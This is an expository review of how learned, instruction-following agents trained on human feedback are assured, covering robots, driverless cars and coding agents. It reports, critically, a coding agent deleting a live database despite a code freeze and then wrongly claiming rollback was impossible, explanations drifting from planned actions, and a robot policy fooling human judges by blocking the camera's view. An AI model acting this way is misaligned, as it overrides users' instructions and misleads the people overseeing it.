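# Assuring learned agents that take goals in natural language and learn from human feedback

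## What these agents are and what assuring them means

An instruction-following agent is a machine or program that takes goals in ordinary language, such as "clear the table", and selects its own actions to pursue them. Companies now build driverless cars, software assistants and home robots that work this way. Their behaviour is learned by a neural network, rather than written rule by rule by engineers. The network learns from recorded examples and from human feedback, in which people demonstrate, compare, score or correct behaviour. Assuring such an agent means producing justified confidence that it is acceptably safe and does what people want. Engineers have a mature approach to assuring aircraft and nuclear plants, but little of it applies to learned agents, which accounts for much of the difficulty.

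Suppose someone tells a home robot to "clear the table". The request doesn't specify which objects to move, in what order, or where to put them. *Hi Robot* (Shi, Ichter and colleagues, 2025) describes a real system, from the robotics company Physical Intelligence, that cleaned messy tables in response to spoken or typed requests. One network takes the request and the current camera images and writes a short command, such as "grasp the cup". A second network takes that command, the images and the positions of the robot's joints, and outputs a short sequence of arm movements. The first network runs again after one second, or immediately if the user speaks. If the user says "that's not trash", the first network processes the objection with the current images and can change its next command.

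### The policy and the networks behind it

Engineers call the function that chooses the next action the policy. In the standard definition, which Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues (2023), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, set out, a policy gives each available action a probability in each state of the world. A kitchen robot has only sensor readings, never the full state, so a more useful form is

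π(aₜ | hₜ, ℓ)

which is the probability of action aₜ at time t, given the history hₜ of what the sensors have recorded and the instruction ℓ. Assurance is in the end a claim about this function across the agent's operating domain: the tasks, users and conditions for which its maker says it is safe.

Real robots often use much less history than the formula allows. According to *Vision-Language-Action Models* (Kadam and Parsa, 2026), most current models act on the present images alone, partly because processing long histories takes a lot of computation and partly because policies trained on them can come to rely on cues that do not cause the right action. Such a robot has no record that someone set a plate aside for a late guest ten minutes ago.

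A vision-language-action model starts as a network trained on images and text from the web, which its developers then train further to output robot movements. They hope that what the network learned about cups and leftovers from the web will carry over to handling them. *π0.7* (Ai, Amin and colleagues, 2026) presents a model of the same name with about 5 billion adjustable parameters, of which 860 million belong to the part that generates movement. Large models of this kind compute only a few times a second, while motors need commands tens of times a second, so the network usually outputs a "chunk" of future movements at once. For a fraction of a second, the arm therefore carries out movements that the network computed before the latest picture arrived.

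Some designs put everything in a single network. Others, such as Hi Robot, use a language model to plan and pass each step to a separate skill. In SayCan, an early planner, a language model scored each skill for relevance to the request, and a learned model estimated the skill's chance of success from the robot's current situation. SayCan multiplied the two scores and chose the skill with the highest product. Suppose "pick up the glass" scores 0.6 for relevance and 0.4 for feasibility, and "pick up the plate" scores 0.5 and 0.9. The products are 0.24 and 0.45, so the robot tries to pick up the plate. In Code as Policies, the language model writes a short program that calls the robot's perception and control functions.

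Quartey (2026), in *Scaling Trusted Autonomy*, argues that this design choice determines which decisions people can examine separately. An engineer can read and check a written command or program before the arm moves, but a single network that goes straight from images to motor commands offers no such point. This advantage of planners is limited. In Hi Robot, the second network receives only the planner's short command, not the user's own words, so a condition such as "but leave Ann's plate" affects the arm only if the planner's commands respect it. The planner also learned to interpret requests partly from examples generated by another model. The developers recorded people operating the robots remotely, cut the recordings into skills of one to three seconds, and had that model invent requests that might have led to each skill.

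There is also evidence that agents sometimes rely less on the instruction than they seem to. *Grounded Semantic Re-Binding for Robust Instruction Generalization in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) cites robustness studies in which high task success coincided with memorisation and weak use of the instruction. Kadam and Parsa likewise review models with near-perfect benchmark scores that fail after small changes to the scene. A robot that clears the table whenever someone says "clear the table" may be responding mainly to the dirty plates. To find out, a tester has to give the robot a different instruction while the dirty plates are still on the table.

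### Where language and feedback enter

An instruction is the most visible way to set an agent's goal through language. It is given as input when the agent is used and does not change the network's parameters.

Developers apply written principles earlier, during training. A developer writes a principle such as "ask before throwing away anything a person might want", and a person or another model judges candidate behaviours against it. The developer then uses those judgements to train the policy. After training, people can still read the principle, but nobody can identify the parameters that implement it.

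Verbal feedback is a comment on what the agent has done or is doing. It can change what the agent does during a task, or developers can use it to train the agent. Telling Hi Robot "Leave it alone" changes only its next command. Ai and colleagues describe a person coaching π0.7 aloud, step by step, through loading a sweet potato into an air fryer, a task that was new to it. The developers can then train the planning network on the coach's words, after which the robot does the task without the coach. This difference matters for assurance because a correction during a task leaves the tested agent unchanged, while training on it produces a new agent, to which the old test results may no longer apply.

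Speech is one form of feedback among several. The table lists the main kinds, with the invented robot as the example.

| Kind of feedback | What the person does | What it tells the developer |
|---|---|---|
| Comparison | Watches two clips and picks the better one | Which is better, though both may be bad |
| Rating | Gives one clip a score from 1 to 5 | A level, if the person uses the scale consistently |
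| Demonstration | Clears the table by steering the arms remotely | One good way to do the whole job |
| Correction | Pushes the arm, or supplies a better movement for a few steps | An improvement on what the robot just did |
| Takeover | Seizes control in the middle of a task | Roughly where things went wrong, and one way to recover |
| Comment | Says "that's not trash" | A reason, which someone or something must interpret |
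| Emergency stop | Presses the stop button | That the behaviour was bad enough to interrupt |

Demonstrations and corrections look similar but carry different information. *Mapping out the Space of Human Feedback for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) treats a demonstration as absolute feedback that usually covers an entire episode, while a correction covers a few steps. *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* (2025) defines a correction as a change from one stretch of behaviour to another that the person prefers. The corrected behaviour is therefore better than the original but may still not be good.

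Comments carry the most detail per judgement. *RLHF Deciphered* (2024), a review of feedback methods for language models, cites a finding that writing a comment takes people only about three times as long as stating a preference, but adds that fitting free-form comments into the usual training method is not straightforward. Kaufmann and colleagues report that comparisons are easier for people to give than ratings, and less biased and inconsistent, but each one conveys little, and a model that learns from them can credit the wrong feature of the behaviour. For example, if the better clips all happened to show a blue tablecloth, the model may score other clips higher for showing one.

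### From comparisons to a training objective

Suppose two clips show the robot clearing the same table. In clip 1 it stacks the plates neatly. In clip 2 it knocks a fork to the floor. A reward model, which is a network that learns from people's judgements to score behaviour as they would, gives the clips scores of r₁ = 2.3 and r₂ = 1.3. The Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952, converts the difference into the probability that a person prefers clip 1:

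P(clip 1 preferred) = σ(r₁ − r₂) = 1 / (1 + exp(r₂ − r₁))

A difference of 0 gives 50%, a difference of 1 gives 73%, and a difference of 3 gives 95%. Training adjusts the reward model to make the choices people made as probable as possible. The penalty for each recorded choice is the negative logarithm of the probability the model assigned to it. If clip 1 scores 1 higher than clip 2, the penalty is about 0.31 when the person chose clip 1 and 1.31 when the person chose clip 2. Over many thousands of choices, lowering the total penalty pushes the scores towards the pattern of human preference.

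Two features of the formula matter for safety. First, only the difference between scores counts, so scores of 12.3 and 11.3 would give the same 73%. The scale has no zero and no mark for "acceptable", so if the robot breaks a glass in both clips, the preferred clip still gets the higher score. Second, the formula treats disagreement as noise around a single scale. When the scores differ by 1, the predicted rate of choices for the lower-scored clip is 27 in 100, whether the judges were careless or came from households that want different things.

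The developer then trains the policy to earn high scores. In language-model training the usual objective has a second term:

maximise E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π₀)

Here x is the situation and the instruction, y is the behaviour, and E is the average over what the policy π does. KL, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, measures how far π has moved from the starting policy π₀. It is the average of log(π(y|x)/π₀(y|x)) over the behaviour of π. β sets how heavily this movement is penalised. Without the penalty, training pushes the policy into behaviour that nobody compared, where high scores are a poor guide to quality, and true quality falls as the score rises. This is called reward over-optimisation.

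In the ideal solution, a behaviour that scores Δr more than its alternative has its starting odds multiplied by exp(Δr/β). If the robot has two behaviours that start out equally likely and differ by 1 in score, the better-scoring one ends at 73% with β = 1 and at 99.995% with β = 0.1. If the starting policy would produce the better-scoring behaviour only once in a million tries, its frequency rises to 2.7 in a million with β = 1 and to about 1 in 50 with β = 0.1. So if the reward model scored that rare behaviour highly by mistake, the size of β determines whether anyone ever sees it. But a large β also keeps the policy close to the starting policy even where that policy is bad, so a robot that starts out gripping glasses too hard will go on doing so.

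Kaufmann and colleagues point to a further mismatch. The developer trains the reward model to predict comparisons between clips but then uses it as a target for a policy, and a model that predicts comparisons well may still be a poor target.

Robots mostly learn differently. The basic objective for π0.7 is imitation, which means making the recorded movements as probable as possible, given the images and the prompt. People score the quality of each recorded episode from 1 to 5 and mark the segments that contain mistakes, and the developers put those labels into the prompt during training. When the robot is in use, the prompt specifies high quality and no mistakes. Kadam and Parsa describe another method, RECAP, which trains on demonstrations, the robot's own attempts and expert interventions, using an estimate of how much better than expected each action turned out. On the hardest of its tasks,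 RECAP more than doubled the rate of work and roughly halved the failure rate. "Trained with human feedback" can therefore refer to several quite different mechanisms, and confidence in an agent has to be based on the one its developer used.

### Verification, validation, assurance, certification

Suppose the robot's makers write the requirement "the robot does not move a glass with liquid in it". Verification is checking whether the robot meets this requirement. Validation is checking whether the requirement is the right one, and a householder who wants half-finished drinks cleared away would say it is not. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) state in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* that engineers can in principle carry out verification with perfect accuracy, but not validation. Validation compares a written requirement with the world and with people's wishes, and neither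 of these is completely written down.

A robot can pass verification and fail validation because, as Quartey notes, a plan can satisfy a specification that misstates the instruction. Engineers of conventional systems also face this problem, but they write their requirements at design time and can debate them for months. An agent that takes goals in language receives a new requirement with each request, usually from someone who has probably never written one, and has seconds to interpret it. Some of the validation therefore happens while the agent is in use.

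Assurance includes both activities and the evidence and reasoning that connect them, which engineers usually present as a structured argument called a safety case. Certification is narrower. *Towards a Framework for Certification of Reliable Autonomous Systems* (Fisher, Mascardi and colleagues, 2020) defines it as an independent body determining that a system complies with the applicable regulations, and describes it as a legal assessment rather than a scientific one. A maker can have good evidence for a robot that no authority has certified. And if the regulations don't cover spoken instructions, a certificate gives little reason to trust how the robot handles them.

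### Where conventional assurance runs out

*Assuring Safety-Critical Machine Learning Enabled Systems*, by Goodloe of NASA's Langley Research Center, describes what the conventional assurance method requires in civil aviation. Engineers begin with requirements and an analysis of hazards, the conditions that can lead to harm. They refine these into what Goodloe calls actionable specifications, which are precise enough to determine the required output for a given input. In the basic form, if condition ψ holds and the system runs, it finishes in a state where φ is true. Programmers turn the specification into code, and at each step someone shows which requirement the new detail serves. Testers then check the code against the requirements. For the most critical aircraft software, they must make every decision in the program, and every condition within each decision, take every possible outcome.

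Bloomfield and Rushby divide the verification into three tasks. The first is to show that the specification captures the requirements, and the second is to show that the code implements the specification. The third, which they call innocuity, is to show that parts of the system not called for by any requirement do no unacceptable harm. Their example is a software library that engineers installed for a few of its functions.

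The instruction "clear the table" is hard to specify this way. The precondition ψ could be that there are dishes on the table and the robot's arms are free. The postcondition φ is that the table is clear, but that leaves open which objects the robot should remove. The plates should certainly go, but whether the flowers, the laptop, the unopened letter or the child's half-built model should go varies between households and between evenings in the same household. Goodloe raises the same difficulty about the much simpler task of recognising birds in photographs, where a developer can have gigabytes of examples and still have no specification of a hummingbird.

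The other half of the method would fail even with a perfect φ, because there is no line of code to trace to it. In Goodloe's phrase, "the data is the algorithm", since the behaviour is determined by billions of parameters that training adjusts all at once. Testers can measure how many artificial neurons their tests activate, but Goodloe considers full neuron coverage easy to reach and not very meaningful. Innocuity looks even harder to show, because a network trained on a large part of the web can do many things that no requirement for a table-clearing robot mentions, and nobody can list them all to show that they are harmless.

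People's comparisons of clips are useful evidence of what they want, but they are only a sample, and they fall far short of a φ that covers cases outside it. A developer might argue that the feedback is still the specification, because thousands of people have compared thousands of clips and the resulting reward model will score any behaviour, including behaviour no one foresaw. But the reward model is a second learned network with no specification of its own to check it against, and its scores rank behaviours without establishing which are good enough.

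Goodloe concludes that the conventional method still works wherever an actionable specification exists, even for a learned component. Examples include a system that warns pilots of collisions and a rule that an aircraft must stay inside a set boundary. Similar rules for the table robot would limit its gripping force, limit its arm speed near a person, and keep the arm out of a certain region. Engineers can write such rules precisely and have ordinary software enforce them, without settling what "clear" means. Bloomfield and Rushby build their approach on this, placing as little trust as possible in the learned parts and as much as possible in simpler components that guard them. They concede that perception is a difficulty. Ordinary software can check a planned movement against a map of the surroundings, but if a learned network produced the map and left out the glass, the software can approve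 a movement that hits it.

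## How the agents behave in cars, software assistants and homes

Driverless cars, coding assistants and home robots all use a learned policy to turn a person's words into actions, but they take in very different amounts of language. A robotaxi passenger gives an address, a programmer may give a coding assistant several pages of requirements, and a householder says "clear the table" and leaves most of the job unspecified. How much an engineer has to assure depends on the amount of language the agent takes in and on who can step in when it gets something wrong.

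### Cars

A passenger in a Waymo robotaxi enters a destination in a phone app, which turns the address into a point on a map before the car moves, so the driving policy has almost nothing to interpret. A few systems also accept driving instructions. Li Auto, a Chinese carmaker, put a vision-language-action model into customers' cars in 2025 and said that drivers could tell it to slow down or pull over, though the driver still has to supervise. NVIDIA offers carmakers a family of driving models called Alpamayo. NVIDIA's *Expanding the Alpamayo Open Platform for Developing Reasoning AVs* (2026) presents version 1.5, which accepts commands such as "turn left in 200m" and plans a path to match.

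Alpamayo's language features are still mostly research and development tools. According to NVIDIA's *LLM Info*, a product page updated in August 2026, the published models run in data centres, not in vehicles. Developers use them to train smaller models that fit the car's own computer, and NVIDIA expects the first production cars with these smaller models around the end of 2026 or early 2027. In January, Kundu (2026) had reported in *Nvidia's Alpamayo AI platform for autonomous cars* that Alpamayo would debut in a Mercedes-Benz CLA due on American roads within months. NVIDIA's later page is the better guide, because there the company lists Mercedes as a partner for in-car computers and warns against assuming that those partners use Alpamayo.

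In October 2026 NVIDIA announced Alpamayo 2 Edge, a model with 2 billion parameters designed to run ten times a second on the in-car computer, according to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *英伟达GTC柏林扩大欧洲自动驾驶合作* (2026). At the same event the ride-hailing company Bolt said it planned to put at least 25,000 robotaxis on European roads using Alpamayo software. Bolt intends to start collecting driving data in Madrid in 2027, but needs regulatory approval first. A smaller model that learns from a teacher model is a different policy, so it needs its own tests even if the teacher has been tested.

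#### How NVIDIA trained Alpamayo-R1

*Alpamayo-R1* (2025), NVIDIA's paper on the first model in the family, describes a policy that writes a sentence or two on what the car should do and why, then plans a path. In the paper's experiments, the model receives video from two front-facing cameras and a record of the car's recent motion, and it can also take text, such as a navigation instruction. It outputs the path as acceleration and steering for roughly the next six seconds, in steps of a tenth of a second.

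The model first learned to predict paths from NVIDIA's collection of 80,000 hours of recorded driving in 25 countries. To teach it to explain those paths, NVIDIA needed recordings labelled with reasons, but its researchers found the existing explanations poor. Some only advised caution, and others cited things that had little to do with the decision, such as sunny weather. In one example, the car drove straight past road works despite a "turn left" command, and the written explanation suggested that the command might apply later.

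NVIDIA therefore set up a stricter procedure. An annotator watches the two seconds before a decision and marks what could have influenced it. The annotator sees the next six seconds only after marking these factors, then chooses the driver's decision from a fixed list (such as yield, change lane or stop for a red light) and writes an explanation using only the marked factors. This keeps later events out of the explanation. People labelled or checked about a tenth of the 700,000 clips, and large models such as GPT-5 labelled the rest. GPT-5 also graded the automatic labels, and its grades agreed with human ones 92% of the time.

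The procedure makes the explanations consistent, but they remain guesses about another person's reasons. Nobody asked the driver why she braked.

In the last stage, the model produced several explanations and paths for the same scene, and training favoured those with the highest reward. A large reasoning model compared each explanation with the reference one and scored it from 0 to 5. Simple rules checked whether the explanation described the path the model had planned, and gave 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. A third reward penalised collisions, jerky movement and distance from the recorded path. As in language-model training, a KL penalty kept the policy near its starting point. Human judgement therefore influenced this policy mostly indirectly, through reference explanations and recorded driving.

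The researchers added the rewards one at a time, which makes the results unusually informative:

| Training | Average distance from recorded path | Explanation score (0 to 5) | Explanation matches path | Close encounters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 2.12 m | 3.1 | 0.62 | 6.9% |
| With explanation reward | 2.19 m | 4.5 | 0.53 | 5.8% |
| With explanation and matching rewards | 1.92 m | 4.5 | 0.85 | 6.2% |
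| With explanation, matching and safety rewards | 1.94 m | 4.4 | 0.83 | 3.7% |

Rewarding only the explanation raised its score by almost half, but the share of explanations that matched the planned path fell from 62% to 53%. A reviewer who read only the explanations would have preferred this version to the previous one. Adding the matching reward raised the share that matched to 85%, but in the final version the rules still found a mismatch, or could not interpret the explanation, in 17% of cases. An engineer can use such explanations to look for the cause of a failure, but they are weak evidence of what the car is about to do.

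#### How NVIDIA tested it

A path that looks good against a recording may fail once the car's own movements change what its cameras see. NVIDIA therefore also let the model drive in AlpaSim, a simulator that rebuilds real scenes from recordings. In 75 difficult 20-second scenarios, NVIDIA compared Alpamayo-R1 with a similar model it had trained to output paths without explanations. Alpamayo-R1 left the road in 11% of scenarios and had close encounters with other road users in 3%, compared with 17% and 4% for the other model.

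The reduction in leaving the road is fairly persuasive, but the reduction in close encounters is not. The two close-encounter rates differ by one percentage point, which is less than one of the 75 scenarios, and the paper gives uncertainties of 2 and 3 points on them. The abstract nonetheless presents the change as a 25% reduction. NVIDIA's product page reports a 35% improvement in close encounters, but the paper gives that figure for leaving the road. When only departures from the road and close encounters for which the car was responsible were counted, the average distance between events was 0.87 km for Alpamayo-R1 and 0.86 km for the comparison model. The other cars and pedestrians replayed their recorded movements, so they could not brake or swerve in response to the simulated car.

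The gap is bigger for an instruction-following agent. None of the models in this simulation received any route information, so the test could not show whether the car would do as someone told it. A separate test in the paper did include a route, and compared predicted paths with recorded ones. The small version's error at six seconds, taking the best of six predictions, was 0.79 m with a route and 0.96 m without, so the model evidently uses the information. But knowing which way the driver turned would help anyone predict the driver's path. A harder test would keep the scene fixed and change the command. NVIDIA suggests using version 1.5 this way, to compare the outcomes of different navigation commands.

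Later versions did better in simulation. NVIDIA reports that Alpamayo 2 Super, with 34 billion parameters, averaged 1.50 ± 0.13 km between events over 913 scenarios, and version 1.5 averaged 1.37 ± 0.10 km. These uncertainties are too large to be sure which of the two did better. NVIDIA made the measurements itself, on teacher models, and they don't estimate how often a finished robotaxi would crash.

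In a test by NVIDIA, Alpamayo-R1 also drove a car through city streets without human intervention. The paper does not give the mileage, so the test shows that the system can work on a road but not how often it fails. The model took 99 milliseconds to make each decision on a workstation graphics processor, including 70 milliseconds to write the explanation. A car at 50 km/h travels about a metre in 70 milliseconds.

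#### Who can step in

In a car with driver assistance, the driver takes over when needed, but a robotaxi has nobody at the wheel. Waymo's remote staff respond to requests from its cars for help, for example with getting past an obstruction, while the onboard software continues to drive. In December 2025, a power cut put out traffic lights across much of San Francisco. Waymo's cars could treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but they sometimes sent staff a request to confirm that it was safe to proceed. They sent so many requests at once that staff were slow to respond. Some cars stood still and added to the congestion, and Waymo suspended its service.

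Each of those cars' actions was defensible on its own. The problem arose because a fleet of them needed help in the same hour, which testing one car at a time would not reveal.

### Software assistants

A software assistant takes the most open-ended instructions of the three. A coding agent asked to build a customer database will write the program, run commands, read the error messages and revise its work. Developers train such agents partly on people's comparisons of answers and partly on automatic checks, such as whether a program passes its tests. These checks are fast and hard to dispute, but a passing test shows only that the program works, not whether the agent had permission to change the files it changed.

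These agents can now complete substantial work, though often with help. In September 2026, OpenAI announced that its systems could, under human direction, carry out well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Help Net Security's report on the announcement, *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI*, added that people had intervened in more than half of the agents' successful tasks of four to eight hours.

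The intervention figure covers only successful tasks. In an invented example where 80 out of 100 long tasks succeed and people stepped in on more than half of those, fewer than 40 of the original 100 succeeded without help. An intervention may also be the answer to a question that the agent was right to ask. For assurance, it would be more useful to count the questions an agent raised itself separately from the mistakes that someone else had to notice, because a person must be watching to catch an agent that deletes a file without asking, but only needs to be available if the agent asks first.

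#### The Replit deletion

In July 2025 Replit's coding agent, which builds programs from customers' descriptions, deleted a live database. The customer was Jason Lemkin, founder of SaaStr, a community for software businesses, who was publicly documenting his use of the agent to build an application. He had called a code freeze, a temporary halt to changes, and by his account had told the agent repeatedly, sometimes in capital letters, to change nothing without his permission.

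On the ninth day the agent ran a command that wiped the production database, which held the application's real data on more than 1,200 executives and nearly as many companies. When Lemkin asked what had happened, the agent replied that it had seen empty results from the database, had "panicked", and had acted against his instructions. It also wrote that a rollback, which restores an earlier saved state, would not work. Lemkin tried one anyway and recovered the data.

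The instruction "Make no changes without permission" was clear, and the agent's later message repeated it correctly, so ambiguity doesn't explain the deletion. The freeze failed because it existed only as text in a conversation, one of many inputs to the policy, while the agent could still alter the live database. If Lemkin's freeze had switched the agent's database connection to read-only, the same command would have produced an error message. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion unacceptable and announced broadly similar changes: automatic separation of development and production databases, and a mode in which the agent can plan but not alter anything.

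The agent's account of its own behaviour deserves little weight as evidence. A language model generated the word "panicked" from the conversation after the event, and the word is not a record of the computation that chose the command. Alpamayo-R1's explanations came before its actions and had been trained to match them, yet they still failed the check in about one case in six. The false message about the rollback did more practical harm, since a customer who believed the message might have given up on the data or overwritten it. Information about how to recover data should come from the system that keeps the backups rather than the agent that caused the loss.

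The deletion shows that a plain prohibition was not enough to stop the agent, even though the agent could repeat it back correctly. A single case cannot show how often coding agents ignore a freeze, and an agent that obeys one in a single test may not on the next run.

### Robots in homes

Someone has to set up the table, watch the robot and put everything back for each attempt, so robot developers can't grade a thousand attempts overnight as they could with a software test suite. Physical Intelligence, the company behind Hi Robot and π0.7, tries to get more learning out of each attempt with its π0.6 line. *π∗0.6* (2025) describes a version that the company trained with RECAP ("RL with Experience and Corrections via Advantage-conditioned Policies").

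The developers first train a policy on demonstrations. The robot then attempts the job by itself while an operator watches and intervenes if necessary, and someone records whether each attempt succeeded. The developers use all these recordings to train a second network, the value function, which uses the camera images and the instruction to estimate how well the attempt is going. In effect, it predicts how many more steps the robot needs to finish, with a heavy penalty for attempts that will fail.

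Suppose the table-clearing robot is holding a plate and the value function predicts 200 more steps. Fifty steps later it predicts 120. The robot has used 50 steps to make 80 steps' worth of progress, so its actions were 30 steps better than expected. This difference is called the advantage. If the robot had fumbled the plate and the prediction had fallen only to 190, the advantage would have been minus 40.

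RECAP turns this number into a label, which is "good" if the action's advantage exceeds a threshold and "bad" otherwise. The developers train the policy on both kinds of action with the label as part of its input, so failed attempts stay in the training data as examples of bad work. When the robot is in use, the policy always gets the "good" label. Earlier work instead exaggerated the difference between good and ordinary actions while the robot was running, and *π∗0.6* notes that strong settings could make the robot's movements extreme and aggressive. The threshold achieves a similar improvement with less of that risk.

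Physical Intelligence applied RECAP to folding laundry, assembling cardboard boxes and making espresso with a professional machine. The company reported that one robot made coffee for 13 hours, and that another folded laundry for over two hours in a home it had not seen before. These trials are much longer than most in robot research. On the hardest tasks, the company reported that RECAP more than doubled throughput and cut failures by about half. Throughput here means successful completions per hour, so a robot can raise it by working faster as well as by failing less. A halved failure rate can also still be high, as when a robot goes from 20 failures in 100 attempts to 10.

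The result also does not show that the robot can do housework in general. The developers refined the policy on particular tasks, each with its own attempts and corrections, so a good record at making espresso gives little information about how the robot would handle an unfamiliar request. The value function rewards finishing the task quickly. Training does not penalise the robot for banging a cup down without breaking it unless the person marking the attempt counts that as a failure. RECAP also treats an operator's corrections as good actions by default, so it trains the policy to imitate careless corrections too.

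*Closing the Lab-to-Store Gap* (2026) describes how other developers adapted RECAP to a humanoid robot for shops. The robot uses one network to interpret images and instructions and another to generate movement. An operator intervenes only to correct erratic or failing behaviour. In each round of improvement, the developers train again from the original pre-trained networks on the enlarged collection of recordings, rather than continue from the previous round's networks, so each round produces a new policy to test.

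#### What a buyer gets

Robots that people can order for their homes do much less by themselves than research demonstrations suggest. The best-known is NEO, a humanoid from 1X, which opened orders in October 2025 at $20,000 and planned its first American deliveries for 2026. 1X said that at delivery NEO would do simple things without help, such as opening doors, fetching objects and switching off lights. For chores it had not learned, the owner could book a session in which a 1X employee would control the robot remotely, using its cameras to see. When Joanna Stern tried NEO for the *Wall Street Journal* before the launch, an operator controlled everything she saw it do, including putting three items into a dishwasher, which took several minutes.

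Remote operation makes it hard to tell how reliable a robot is. A household that sees a cleared table every evening may conclude that the robot is reliable, when a person did the difficult part. 1X can also use the operator's movements as training demonstrations, so the same session both completes the chore and provides feedback. Assessors need separate figures for what the robot completed alone and what an operator completed. They also need to find out what the robot does if the connection drops while it is holding a pan.

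Other makers avoid most of the problem by promising less. China Daily's *Robotics companies eye homes as potential market* (2026) describes two small robots that the Chinese company Qiyuan expected to deliver soon. The Q1 is 88 centimetres tall, weighs 15 kilograms and is meant for companionship and entertainment, not housework. Qiyuan presents its small size partly as a safety measure. Limiting a robot's size is an old method of assurance and a good one, because a light robot with limited force can do only limited damage, whatever its policy outputs.

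#### How household robots go wrong

Tsai, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Building Trustworthy Household Robots through Open-World Safety*, are more concerned with harm that a robot causes while passing every separate check than with obvious failures such as dropping things. In one of their thought experiments, a robot has to move a desk lamp whose cord has caught around the handle of a glass pitcher. A collision check would approve the movement because the arm's path is clear and the arm never touches the pitcher, but the cord drags the pitcher off the table.

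Another of their examples concerns memory. A robot wipes up paint with a dark cloth, is interrupted while rinsing it, and is later asked to wipe a pale chair. The folded cloth looks clean, and the task record may even list the rinsing as done. A policy that acts only on the present image, as most current vision-language-action models do, has no way to avoid ruining the chair. Quartey identifies a related weakness in robots that do keep a map of the room. Each time the robot moves an object, the map becomes outdated, so the robot may plan its next task using the object's old position.

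The Berkeley researchers chose these hypothetical cases to expose gaps, and the cases don't show how often such accidents happen. They do explain why a long run at the espresso machine is limited evidence of how an agent would behave in a kitchen. The machine stays in one place, and each coffee starts under much the same conditions.

### What a mistake costs in each setting

Whether an agent can stop safely depends on what it is doing. A coding agent can usually stop between commands without harm, but stopping halfway through a database change may leave the data inconsistent. A car can normally brake or pull over, but a stationary car can become an obstruction, as happened during the San Francisco power cut. Tsai and colleagues point out that a household robot has no simple reset. If someone cancels a request while the robot is carrying a full container, it still has to put the container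 down somewhere stable. An emergency stop that cuts power to the arm could cause the spill the user wanted to prevent.

Whether an error can be reversed varies even within one setting. Lemkin recovered his data because a saved copy existed, but if an agent had emailed the same records to strangers, restoring a copy would not have undone the disclosure. In a home, most errors are minor and easy to correct, such as when the robot put the letter in the wrong drawer. The serious ones involve heat, liquid, glass or a person standing in the way, and they can't be undone.

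Feedback isn't always best where mistakes are most dangerous. Coding agents get the most precise feedback, from automatic tests, but those tests don't check whether the agent had permission to act, which was the issue in the Replit case. Developers of driving systems have vast numbers of recordings of competent driving but comparatively few of the rare emergencies that matter most. Home robots learn from detailed demonstrations and takeovers, but each one takes a person's time, and the person giving the correction may not share the householder's idea of a clear table.

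| | Driverless car | Software assistant | Home robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reversibility | A wrong turn costs minutes; an injury is permanent | Good for data with backups; poor for sent messages, payments and leaked secrets | Good for misplaced objects; poor for breakage, burns and injuries |
| Speed of harm | Under a second; at 50 km/h the car covers about 14 metres each second | Seconds for a single command, though people may discover the damage much later | About a second for a drop or a blow; hours for a dirty cloth or a forgotten stove |
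| Safe stop | Usually available by braking or pulling over, but a stopped car can block or endanger others | Usually available between commands; risky in the middle of a change | Depends on the load; the robot may have to put something down or switch something off first |
| Quality of feedback | Abundant recordings of normal driving, few of emergencies; people or models write the reasons afterwards | Fast, exact tests of whether code works; little on whether the action was allowed | Detailed but scarce and specific to each task; households want different results |

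## Finding where the intended goal is lost

When an agent does something its user did not want, the intended goal may have been lost at any of five points. The user's words may leave out part of the intention. The people who judge the agent's behaviour during training may misjudge it, or the reward model may learn the wrong criteria from their judgements. Training may then push the policy towards behaviour that the reward model cannot score reliably. Finally, a policy that did well in training may fail in an unfamiliar setting, such as a kitchen unlike those it trained in.

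Misspecification is a difference between what people want and what the instruction, feedback or written rule rewards or permits. The repair depends on where the difference arose. Collecting more comparisons from human judges won't add a condition that nobody mentioned, and rewording the instruction won't help if the judges can't see what a robot's gripper is doing.

### From intention to words

People leave conditions unstated because another person would infer them. Saisubramanian (2024), in *User-Aligned Assessment of Agent Learning and Operation for Reliable Autonomy*, gives the hypothetical example of a cleaning robot whose developers assess it by how clean the floor is. The robot sprays water on the power sockets as it works, but it scores well because the floor is clean, and the results don't record the wet sockets. Developers often learn of such side effects only after deployment.

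Training on feedback doesn't avoid the problem, because the people who give the feedback also work from a written description. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) gave contractors one or two sentences about each task, then asked them to compare hundreds or thousands of pairs of clips. For one simulated walking robot, the researchers asked them to prefer clips in which it was "standing upright". The resulting policy did clearly better than one trained on automatic comparisons, which the researchers attributed to the added condition. Leaving out a phrase like this can presumably do comparable damage.

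Sometimes an instruction is complete, but people want different things. Suppose 60 of 100 judges want the hypothetical table-clearing robot to remove newspapers and 40 want it to leave them. The Bradley-Terry model fits this split with a score difference of log(60/40), or about 0.41. If the policy starts out equally likely to do either, training with a weak penalty on divergence (β = 0.1) multiplies the odds of removal by exp(4.1). The robot then removes newspapers 98% of the time, even in the homes of people who want them left.

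A tester can look for unstated conditions by recording the whole room before and after the task, listing every change, and asking people from different households which changes they would object to. The tester should keep the answers separate, since averaging them hides disagreement. This method would catch the missing newspaper, but it would catch the wet socket only if the sensors register water and the test took place near a socket. The agent can also recover some conditions by asking the user during the task, but only if it recognises that one is missing.

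Saisubramanian describes a repair in which the agent learns from feedback to predict side effects in new situations, then plans around them with little loss in task performance. Because the agent has to learn from side effects that people have already seen, the repair suits minor ones, such as a scratched table, better than severe ones, such as a fire.

### From behaviour to human judgement

The best-known failure of judgement comes from the same research as the contractors' comparisons. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) describes a simulated robot that had to grasp an object while people judged video clips of its attempts. The policy learned to place the gripper between the camera and the object, which looks much like a grasp in a flat image. The judges mistook this for a grasp and approved, so training made the behaviour more frequent. The policy could have learned this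 without representing the judges, let alone planning to fool them.

OpenAI fixed the problem by drawing thick white lines in the scene, which helped people estimate depth. The fix worked because someone had noticed the trick and knew which cue was missing. A judge watching the table robot also can't see some things, such as whether it wiped underneath a plate or how hard it squeezed a glass.

Short clips also hide consequences. In a two-second clip, a glass left on the edge of the draining board looks like one safely put away. Christiano and colleagues used clips of one or two seconds, and contractors typically took three to five seconds to compare a pair. On the video game Qbert, the policy trained on these comparisons never got past the first level. The researchers suggest this may be because short clips of that game are confusing.

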